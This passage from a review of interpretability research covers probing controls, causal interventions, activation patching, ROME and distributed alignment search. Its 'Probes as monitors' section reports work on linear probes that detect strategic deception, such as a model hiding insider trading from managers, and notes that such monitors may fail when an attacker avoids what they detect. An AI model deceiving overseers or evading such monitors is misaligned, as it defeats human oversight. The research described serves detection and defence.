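Hewitt and Liang devised a way to measure memorisation directly. They worked with ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and with the same 45 part-of-speech tags. For their "control task" they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word then kept wherever it appeared. If "dog" drew the tag for prepositions, it was a preposition in every sentence. No language model has a reason to represent such tags, so the probe can only get them right by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The selectivity of a probe is the difference

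selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The probes they trained on ELMo's first layer gave these results, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger MLP was 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags and 21.6 points better on the random ones, so its tiny advantage on the real tags could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely hurt performance on the real task, which suggests that the usual probes were much bigger than necessary. Dropout, the most popular way of keeping probes simple, switches off random units during training, but it did not reliably make MLPs more selective.

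On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, one MLP scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on random ones, a selectivity of −0.7. Even after Hewitt and Liang tuned the settings for selectivity, the most accurate probe was still an MLP, so some information about sentence structure may not be available to a simpler probe.

Ranking layers by selectivity can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. A linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). A probe on an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. The second layer was therefore only 0.3 points more accurate than random weights, but its higher selectivity suggests that the probe on it depended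 less on recognising individual words.

Other NLP researchers soon challenged the design. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that a control task forces "love" to be always a noun or always a verb, so the task is unlike language and rewards pure memorisation. They also rejected the preference for simple probes, arguing that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of how much information about a property an activation contains. This is right if the aim is to estimate information, but a high estimate does not show that the model has made the property easy to use, because even a full record of the input contains all the information about its grammar.

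*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Voita and Titov, includes ease of learning in the score. The score is the number of bits needed to send someone the correct labels when both sender and receiver have the activations. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a label at 50% takes one bit and a label at 99% takes about 0.014. In one version of the method, the probe predicts each new batch of labels after training only on the earlier batches. A probe that has to memorise therefore needs many more bits for the early batches than one that learns from a few examples. This measure in effect includes the 1% test that Zhang and Bowman ran separately.

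Control tasks also rest on a questionable assumption, that random labels guarantee the representation contributes nothing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption after testing a probe that gives the task to the language model as a prompt. The probe reached 74.48% accuracy on randomly assigned part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although a different test had suggested the opposite.

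Li and Subramani ran control tasks on their 25 models and found another limit. On a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy, the selectivity of their inflection probes was between 0.4 and 0.6, but for lemmas it was close to zero. The models may still represent lemmas. To name a lemma, a probe mostly has to recognise the word, and it has to do the same to predict the control task's random labels, so the control can't separate the two.

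### Did the model use it?

Controls of this kind say whether a property is in the activations, and the first section gave examples of properties that are present but unused. NLP researchers began to use probes to test for use in 2018. At the first BlackboxNLP workshop, Giulianelli and colleagues presented *Under the Hood*, in which they trained classifiers to predict the number of the subject from an LSTM's hidden states. They then used the classifier to correct the network while it was reading difficult sentences. If L is the classifier's error, measured against the true number, each correction changed the hidden state by a small step:

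h′ = h − η · ∂L/∂h

The derivative gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After a few such steps, the classifier read the right number from the state. The LSTM then continued from the edited state and chose the correct verb much more often. Editing the state along a direction that the network ignored would not have had this effect, so the classifier had found a direction that affected the prediction.

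In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues did the reverse and removed the information. They used iterative nullspace projection, an algorithm Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020. The algorithm trains a linear probe and erases the probe's direction from every activation, the same edit as Hao and Linzen's with α = 1. It then trains a new probe on the edited activations, erases that probe's direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. One round is often not enough. Suppose plural nouns have the activation (1, 1) and singular nouns (−1, −1), and the first probe uses only the first entry. Erasing that probe's direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a second probe can still tell apart. After the second round, both are (0, 0).

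The last step is to run the rest of the language model on the edited activations and see how its predictions change. Elazar and colleagues had BERT predict every word in unmasked sentences, which it normally did with about 94% accuracy. Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered accuracy to about 62%, while removing information about named entities lowered it only to about 83%, although probes had recovered both properties with over 90% accuracy. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at about 90% and 93%, respectively, so the size of the edit explains only a small part of the difference between the two properties. Across the properties they tested, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT depended on the property.

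When a property is removed from a model's representations, a large effect on behaviour is easier to interpret than a small one. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the model ignores the property, because the model may hold a second copy of it or reach the same answer by another route. The removal can also be incomplete or damage other information. High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee control in current models either. Li and Subramani found that in models whose middle layers compress information into few dimensions, adding a direction there changed behaviour less than elsewhere, even though probes on those layers stayed accurate.

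### A board inside a Transformer

The best-known probing study that people call mechanistic is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which trained an eight-layer Transformer on the moves of Othello games, written as lists of squares. In Othello, two players place black and white discs, and a move turns over any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The training data for the model, Othello-GPT, included neither the board nor the rules, but the model learned to predict legal moves almost without error. The study tested whether the model kept track of the board or had only learned which moves tend to follow which.

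They trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. In the version of the model trained on computer-generated games, nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, but linear probes were wrong on more than 20%. On a network with random weights, the untrained baseline from older probing work, nonlinear probes were wrong on about a quarter of squares, so the probe had not worked out the board by itself.

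An intervention provided stronger evidence. The researchers picked a square, changed its disc from black to white in their own record of the board, and adjusted the model's activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the edited board. Giulianelli and colleagues had used the same operation to correct grammatical number. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, with an average of 0.12 wrong moves per board, compared with 2.68 without the change to the activations. Similar edits worked for boards that could never arise in real play, which a table of memorised games could not explain.

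The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Linear probes then recovered the board state with an accuracy above 99% in the later layers. Let m = 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for the opponent's, and let t = 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. A disc is black when m × t = 1. A linear probe can compute a weighted sum of m and t but cannot multiply them, whereas an MLP can learn to.

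Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg could then change a disc's owner by editing the activation along the probe's direction, with about as much success as the earlier gradient method. Their result bears on the dispute over simple and complex probes. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms that researchers had not thought to try, so linear probes had failed and the success of a nonlinear probe had looked like evidence of a nonlinear representation. None of the controls would have revealed this, because they all take the labels as given. The paper appeared at BlackboxNLP, so by 2023 the older community's workshop was publishing work by one of the newer community's leading figures.

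### A probe that needs no training

In August 2020 an author who writes as nostalgebraist published a post about GPT-2 on LessWrong under the title *interpreting GPT: the logit lens*. The logit lens takes the model's output matrix, W_U, and applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer instead of the last one:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ, and norm is the model's own final rescaling step. The result is a list of next-word probabilities, as if the model had stopped at that layer. For "The man I saw yesterday", a researcher could see at which layer "is" becomes more probable than "are".

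The logit lens is a linear probe whose labels are the whole vocabulary and whose weights come from the model. Since nothing is trained, the lens cannot memorise, so Hewitt and Liang's main concern does not apply. But it can only show which next word the residual stream would predict if decoded at that layer. A layer may encode that the subject is singular in a form that later layers convert into a preference for "is", and the lens would miss it.

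The lens is also unreliable in layers that organise information differently from the final layer. The "tuned lens" addresses this by learning a separate conversion for each layer, so that the intermediate prediction comes close to the final one. Because these conversions are trained, the old question of what the training has added applies again. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps of a computation more often than the original lens does. They also describe a version that Gurnee and colleagues published in 2026, which converts an activation by measuring how small changes to it affect the final layer, averaged over many prompts. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this version's readings were most informative from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth.

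Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the logit lens as a probe that follows the model's own processing, and cite a 2022 NLP paper by Pimentel and colleagues for the general idea. But the forum post on the logit lens came two years before that paper, so at least in this case, the newer community did not rediscover published NLP work. The criticism that a readable activation may play no part in the model's output still applies to the logit lens as much as to any other probe.

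### Probes as monitors

Recent probes often target things the model might conceal, unlike grammar or board games, where a researcher can look up the correct answer. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. To build one training set, they told the model to be honest or dishonest about simple facts. They scored each response by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. They then applied the probes to quite different situations, such as one where the model hides insider trading from its managers.

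Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes reached between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the best probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive ones. They still judged this too weak to be a robust defence. Part of the problem is that false alarms outnumber real detections when deception is rare. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, a probe with those rates flags at least 95 of them, along with about 10,000 honest ones.

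A probe suits this kind of screening because it adds very little computation. The model already produces the activations when it answers, and for Llama 70B a linear probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, whereas the model has 70 billion weights. A company can run the probe on every exchange and send the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic describe a staged system that combines linear probes with separate classifiers and is meant to stop people from tricking a model into giving dangerous help. They report that the system needed one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that read every exchange, and that it refused 0.05% of requests in production traffic.

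In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes that detect attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks. Probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones. This might happen when a probe averages over tokens, since 20 suspicious tokens in a text of 10,000 make up 0.2% of the average. New ways of combining the tokens helped with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to cope with long conversations and deliberate attacks. Pairing a probe with a language model that judged the text gave the best balance of accuracy and compute. Google has since put probes of this kind into public versions of Gemini.

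For this purpose, it matters less whether the model uses what the probe detects, because a probe can be useful even if it detects only a side effect. But such a probe may stop working when the topic changes or when an attacker learns to avoid the side effect, so tests on unfamiliar and hostile inputs matter more than a causal test. Barez and colleagues similarly accept probes for early detection and triage, but not as a basis for judging whether a model is safe or aligned.

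### What the newer probes added

The linear probe has hardly changed. Researchers fit the same equation to an LSTM in 2018 and to a 70-billion-parameter model in 2025, and the first Othello edits repeated a technique that Giulianelli and colleagues had published four years earlier. What people look for, and why, has changed more. Earlier studies looked mainly for linguistic categories, while newer ones look for the state of a game, the truth of a statement or an intention to deceive, and companies now run probes on live traffic. Work on long texts has added some new designs for combining tokens, and the logit lens was a new way to read a layer.

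Barez and colleagues do not count probing on its own as mechanistic interpretability, because it shows what someone can decode from a model and not what the model does with it. Under that definition, the amnesic experiments qualify better than many recent probes, even though Elazar and colleagues worked in NLP and did not use the new name. Researchers who also want to explain how the model produces the signal that a probe reads have to trace the components that write it.

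The older controls are still used, but unevenly. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) closely follows Hewitt and Liang's method, giving each word a random part of speech and subtracting the accuracy on this control task from the probe's accuracy on the real one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to a newer problem, predicting whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the study trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

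Random labels for words make less sense for deception, which is a property of a whole response and depends on context. It is more useful to compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text. If the classifier does as well, using the activations has saved money but provided no information beyond what was in the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made a similar comparison, and the Google DeepMind team also tested its probes against models that read the text.

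Newer tools still have the problem that Zhang and Bowman described. In LatentQA, one of several recent methods of this type, a language model receives an activation from another model and answers questions about it in plain English. The answering model is a probe with a very large capacity, trained on activations paired with questions and answers. It may reconstruct the original prompt and infer a plausible answer from that instead of reporting what the activation represents, much as the probes on untrained LSTMs recovered the neighbouring words. Barez and colleagues report that studies from 2026 found such shortcuts to be severe and common.

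## Changing activations to test causes

Even an accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information it detects. This is why causality became the usual criterion for calling work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe derive the name from causal mechanisms, which are functions that turn some variables (the causes) into others (the effects). They add that neural networks are better suited to causal study than brains because researchers can intervene on them directly. If interventions make research mechanistic, then whether mechanistic interpretability is new depends partly on who used them first.

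### Swapping one activation for another

Suppose a language model correctly completes "2 * (3 + 5) =" with 16, and a researcher suspects that one of its activations holds the sum in the brackets. She can test this with activation patching. She runs the model on "3 * (2 + 1) =", which it completes with 9, and saves the activation from the same place. Then she runs "2 * (3 + 5) =" again, replaces the activation there with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If she is right, the model will now multiply 2 by 3 and answer 6.

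This is a sharp prediction, because 6 is not the answer to either problem, and other hypotheses about the activation predict other answers:

| What the activation holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum in the brackets | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The number before the brackets | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| The final answer | 9 |
| Nothing that the model uses | 16 |

A single 6 could still be a coincidence, so the researcher would repeat the test with many pairs of problems.

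A cruder test sets the activation to zero. The model may never normally produce an activation of zeros, so a wrong answer might only mean that the later layers received an input unlike any in training. Replacing the activation with its mean over many texts is usually safer, because this removes what distinguishes the texts but keeps what they have in common. The mean still carries information, though, so if the sums in those texts average 7, the model might answer 14. Both tests can show that the model depends on something at that place, but they can't identify it as precisely as a swap can.

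Mueller and colleagues cover all three operations with one formula:

indirect effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is a measure of the output for the text x, such as the probability of the right answer, and z is the activation, whose natural value is z₁. "Do" means that the researcher sets z to z₂, which may be zero, a mean or the value from another text.

Patching is limited in practice because it needs well-matched pairs of texts. For example, it is unclear what to swap between "2 * (3 + 5)" and "(1 + 2) * (3 + 5)". A researcher who keeps only the pairs that match well may make her hypothesis look better than it is.

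### The first interventions

Mueller and colleagues see the first signs of the current causal work in 2017 and 2018, when some studies switched individual neurons on or off and Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to correct an LSTM's hidden states. By 2019, researchers were also manipulating neurons to steer machine translation. All of this came before Olah first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" in public. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many older neuron studies checked their findings with interventions, although few were causal by design.

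Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, designed their whole study to test causes. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, separates a cause's direct effect from its indirect effect through another variable, called the mediator. For example, a drug may affect recovery directly, but also indirectly if it causes headaches and patients take aspirin that affects their recovery. Vig and colleagues treated a change to the text as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin. They could run the same network on both versions of a text, whereas medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

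They applied the method to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. They used the ratio of the two, y, as their measure of bias, and here it was 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They defined three effects of this replacement, where z is the activation of the mediator:

total effect = y("man") / y("nurse") − 1

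direct effect = y("man", with z from "nurse") / y("nurse") − 1

indirect effect = y("nurse", with z from "man") / y("nurse") − 1

The total effect in this example is about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, a researcher runs the model on the sentence about the nurse but replaces that neuron's activation with its value from the sentence about the man. This is called activation patching. If the replacement raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 1.

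Vig and colleagues tested 2,873 such texts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The average total effect was 112 in the small version of GPT-2 but only 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so the bias came from training. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the word embeddings and the first layer, which suggests that much of the bias about professions is already in the profession word's own vector.

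Attention heads showed a different pattern. In a second experiment, Vig and colleagues changed where the heads attended in sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". Changing 10 of the small model's 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the heads with the strongest effects were in the middle layers. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect.

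Newcomers to language models had a fair chance of seeing this work, because Vig and colleagues also presented it at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, as *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020).

Geiger, Richardson and Potts described a similar technique in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, also released in April 2020. They cited Vig and colleagues and called the swap an "interchange intervention". They used it to test a complete but very short algorithm. The algorithm first finds the relation between the two words that differ and stores it in a variable, then reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not". For example, "dance" entails "move" because anyone who dances moves, and adding "not" reverses this, so that "not move" entails "not dance".

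Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on sentence pairs of this kind and looked for the variable in 36 of its activation vectors. Probes could read the relation from 34 of them, so probing barely narrowed the search. The researchers then used trial swaps to pick the most promising vector and ran about 7 million interventions on it, one for every pairing of their 2,678 examples. If the vector held the variable, each swap should have changed BERT's answer only when the two examples had different relations.

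A search through the results found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which BERT behaved as the algorithm predicted. If the effects had been random, the expected number of such groups with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸. But even the largest group contained less than 4% of the examples, and its examples used only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the data. Geiger and colleagues therefore claimed only that BERT partly implemented the algorithm. They had run the full test at only one place in BERT, which might store the relation in different places for different sentences.

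These two studies came out about a month after the first Circuits post. By then, NLP researchers were measuring the causal effects of single components and testing whether a Transformer followed a specified algorithm, but they did not call either mechanistic interpretability.

### How the credit moved to ROME

The 2022 paper that Nanda's guide credited with activation patching is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues, which people usually call ROME after its editing method, Rank-One Model Editing. It asks where GPT-2 stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Its technique for finding them, causal tracing, takes three runs. The first processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the model predicts "Seattle". In the second, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually spoils the prediction.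 The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one activation to its value from the first run. The indirect effect is the increase in the probability of the right answer:

indirect effect = P("Seattle", noise and one restored activation) − P("Seattle", noise)

This version of patching doesn't need a second, matching text. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at the last token of the subject, after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the outputs of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

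They tested the idea by rewriting a fact in the weights. They treated the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that turns a "key" vector k, which stands for the subject, into a "value" vector v, which holds facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the subject's key, k\*, by averaging activations over short texts that end in "Space Needle". Next it searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes W. If every direction is equally common among the keys, the change is

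W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)k\*ᵀ / (k\*ᵀk\*)

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives v\*, while a key at right angles to k\* still gives its old value. The full method also uses statistics from Wikipedia text to limit damage to other facts.

Meng and colleagues wrote that Vig and colleagues had shown that causal mediation analysis naturally suited this kind of problem, and they did not claim to have invented patching. Belinkov co-wrote both papers. Later readers misattributed the invention to Meng and colleagues. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, a 2023 paper that Nanda co-wrote, corrected this by describing patching as a variant of causal mediation analysis, citing Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues, and crediting Meng and colleagues only with the version that uses noise. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) likewise calls causal tracing "essentially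 causal mediation analysis".

The different names probably made the mistake easier. The operation is clearly older than its popular name, but the episode is weaker evidence of neglect than it first seems. The paper that received too much credit had cited its predecessor, and a correction appeared in the literature about a year later.

### Finding a fact and editing it

ROME seemed to confirm its own explanation, because causal tracing pointed to certain layers and edits to those layers worked. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether the two were related for individual facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, already knew. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored activations around a given layer:

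tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noise) / (P_clean − P_noise)

In one of their examples, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some activations had raised it to 0.462, recovering half of the lost probability, the tracing effect would have been 0.5. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at the same layer and measured how close that answer's probability came to 1.

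If facts are easiest to change where tracing finds them, the tracing effect and editing success should rise together. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, their correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Edits to layers 4 to 9, which the usual editing methods change, worked even though tracing placed many facts outside those layers.

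Average editing success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The original inference still fails, because if an edit succeeds wherever it is made, its success can't show where the fact was stored before. The edited layer may override a fact stored elsewhere. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well.

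Hase and colleagues tried to restore the connection between tracing results and editing success with four other editing tasks. In the task closest to causal tracing, they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. Tracing results predicted success somewhat in that task, but the choice of layer predicted it much better. They still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to locate information in activations.

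The result weakens a common form of evidence in both communities. Hase and colleagues list many studies that edited one part of a model, observed the expected change, and used this to support a claim about what that part represents. Such an edit shows that the part can affect the behaviour. To show that it matters more than other parts, researchers also have to edit those parts and find a smaller effect.

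### From a swap to an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues admitted in 2020 that their interchange interventions lacked a formal basis, which the theory of causal abstraction has since provided. The theory treats both the network and a proposed algorithm as systems of causes and effects. The test is whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the network. In the arithmetic example, the algorithm's only intermediate variable is the sum. Changing the sum from 8 to 3 changes the algorithm's answer from 16 to 6, and swapping the matching activation should change the network's answer in the same way.

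Researchers score the match by interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm agree / all swaps tested

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for every variable means every possible intervention has the same effect on both. That comes closer to the end-to-end explanation Geiger and others ask for than patching a single component does.

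So far, the method assumes that each variable has some neurons or a whole activation vector to itself. But as the earlier example with "keys" and "dog" showed, a property may be a direction that runs across several neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds such directions by training. Let b be the activation from the text whose answer the researcher wants to change, called the base, and s the activation from the other text, the source. DAS replaces b with

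b′ = b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb)

The rows of the matrix R are perpendicular directions of length one. Rb and Rs are the values of the base and source activations along these directions. The formula replaces the base's values with the source's and leaves the part of the base activation perpendicular to these directions unchanged.

The invented noun vectors from the first section show how it works. The base is "keys", with the vector (2.2, −0.4), and the source is "dog", with (−2.2, 0.4). R has one row, the number direction (0.6, 0.8), so Rb = 1, Rs = −1 and Rs − Rb = −2. Multiplying the direction by −2 gives (−1.2, −1.6), and adding this to the base gives (1.0, −2.0), which is the vector for "key". The noun has become singular, like "dog", but still refers to an object.

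In practice the direction is unknown, so DAS starts with a guess, makes many swaps, and compares the network's answers with the algorithm's. Gradient descent then adjusts R to make the answers agree more often, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis, meaning the swap applies to new coordinates instead of individual neurons.

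The first version still required a researcher to try different numbers of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) set this number through training instead, which made it possible to use the method on Alpaca, a much larger language model than those in the original experiments.

The original paper found perfect alignments for two variables: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another. The entailment variable could be broken down into smaller representations of which words were present, but the equality variable could not. A network could therefore match the algorithm's entailment variable perfectly while storing the identities of the words.

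DAS is closely related to a linear probe, since both learn directions from labelled examples. A probe is trained to find directions that predict a property, and researchers such as Hao and Linzen tested the effect of changing those directions afterwards. DAS is trained to find directions that produce the intended effect when changed. This is a real change of method, but it came from researchers who had already published on causal tests in NLP, which is evidence against the claim that the newer community alone brought causal testing to the field.

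### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Selecting directions by their effect can pick out ones that the model doesn't normally use to represent the property. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing an activation along such a direction can still alter the output as intended.

For example, suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary noun, so a plural noun has the vector (1, 0) and a singular noun has (−1, 0). If the second entry were changed to 1, later layers would produce a plural verb, and if it were changed to −1, they would produce a singular one. The model normally chooses its verbs in some other way.

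If DAS uses the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, swapping the singular noun's value into the plural noun's activations gives (0, −1). The second entry is now −1, so the model chooses a singular verb. The swap used the first entry's information about number to change the second entry, although neither entry normally affects the model's choice of verb. Makelov and colleagues call the second entry a "dormant parallel pathway" and the false impression of understanding an interpretability illusion. They want further evidence that a direction is faithful to the model, but they do not reject patching along directions.

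In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. A test based on it may therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. They still said the examples had advanced the field.

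The two sides agree that the edited network behaves differently. It is harder to say whether a pathway that becomes active only after an intervention belongs in an explanation of the unedited model. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output, but a good explanation of how the model chooses verbs on ordinary text should leave the pathway out, because it is inactive there.

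This question also applies to older interventions. Hao and Linzen got their strongest effect by moving BERT's activations well past the mirror image, to values that ordinary sentences may not produce. Their check on other words makes general damage unlikely, but the effect could still come from a pathway that ordinary sentences don't use.

### Maps that are too powerful

DAS can only find variables that correspond to directions, because R is linear. Some properties have more complicated representations, which a nonlinear map could capture. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without a limit on the map, almost any network can be matched perfectly with almost any algorithm.

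Their procedure has the same steps as DAS. An invertible function φ turns an activation into new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of these, and the inverse function turns the result back into an activation:

h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with some coordinates from the source)

The proof rests on two fairly weak assumptions: different inputs produce different activations, and the later layers can produce every possible output. The first means that the activation still contains the whole input, so φ can compute the algorithm's variable from it even if the network never does. The second means that, for any answer the algorithm gives after a swap, some activation leads the network to that answer. A sufficiently flexible φ can supply that activation, so φ itself performs the computation that the researcher meant to find in the network.

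Experiments showed that this can happen in practice. With nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% accuracy on an equality task in networks with random weights. They also tested Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Their maps reached 100% accuracy in language models with random weights, which can't do this task. The smallest trained Pythia models couldn't do the task either, but still matched the algorithm.

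Probing had the same problem. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe could learn random word labels, and Zhang and Bowman's probes extracted grammar from an untrained LSTM. Interventions were meant to resolve doubts about probes by showing what a model uses, but a learned intervention, like a probe, can perform part of the computation itself. Tiago Pimentel, who argued in 2020 against preferring simple probes, co-authored the 2025 proof. As with probes, researchers must choose how complex a map to allow. A linear map may miss what a network represents nonlinearly, and an unrestricted one can find an algorithm the network doesn't implement.

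Researchers who use DAS reply that a map should also work on cases it was not trained on. A map that has only memorised the training examples should fail on new names or sentence patterns, and so should a map fitted to a random network. This is a good practical test, and stricter than high accuracy on familiar examples. It does not remove the theoretical problem, because the proof covers maps that work on every input, including new ones. Researchers also cannot run the test if they train the map on all the relevant cases, which would otherwise give the strongest evidence of a match.

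Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed. This suggests a partial solution. Researchers could report how complex a map has to be, instead of only whether some map works, much as Voita and Titov counted the bits that a probe needs. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies.

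A perfect match would not single out one algorithm either. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat agreement with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient to show that a network implements it. They test whether two networks use the same algorithm, which they can do without identifying it. They change parts of each network in ways that don't affect its behaviour, then compare the networks' activations.

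Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 Transformers that checked whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. They had built the networks to use six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. The result is encouraging, but researchers still have to find out what the shared algorithm is.

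### Can causality draw the line?

Researchers can use all the main methods in causal tests, so classifying the methods themselves as correlational or causal is less useful than it sounds. Mueller and colleagues do this, placing sparse autoencoders in the first group and methods such as DAS in the second. A probe only predicts a property, but its weights also give a direction along which to edit an activation. Researchers can also remove one of the features a sparse autoencoder uses to describe an activation and then run the rest of the model, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did with plural nouns.

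Even the gradients behind saliency maps have a causal reading, because a gradient predicts the effect of a small change. For a swap from b to s, the estimate is

estimated effect = (s − b) · ∂m/∂b

If the output measure m rises by 0.3 for each unit of a neuron's activation and the swap adds 0.2 units, the estimated effect is 0.06. The estimate may be inaccurate for a large swap, because the gradient can change as the activation changes, but researchers can check it by making the swap.

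A study is mechanistic in the narrow technical sense only if it tests causes, whichever tool it uses. Giulianelli and colleagues' 2018 work with a probe qualifies because they changed hidden states and measured the effect on the verb. A catalogue of features from a sparse autoencoder qualifies only if someone also tests what the features do. An intervention alone doesn't guarantee a good explanation, since a researcher who patches every activation in a large model and reports only the largest effect may have found a coincidence.

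The distinction between correlation and causation still matters for each claim, but it doesn't separate the two communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current mechanistic interpretability research rarely refers to causality, despite the origin of its name. In research on attention, however, they find that newer studies use causal tests to support their results more often than older ones did.

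## From single attention heads to circuits

NLP researchers began testing what individual attention heads do in about 2018, soon after the Transformer appeared. By 2020 they had identified heads that track grammatical relations and worked out which heads a model could do without. Circuits researchers also study how heads produce their attention patterns and how several heads work together. This may be the newer community's best claim to novelty.

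### Heads that track grammar

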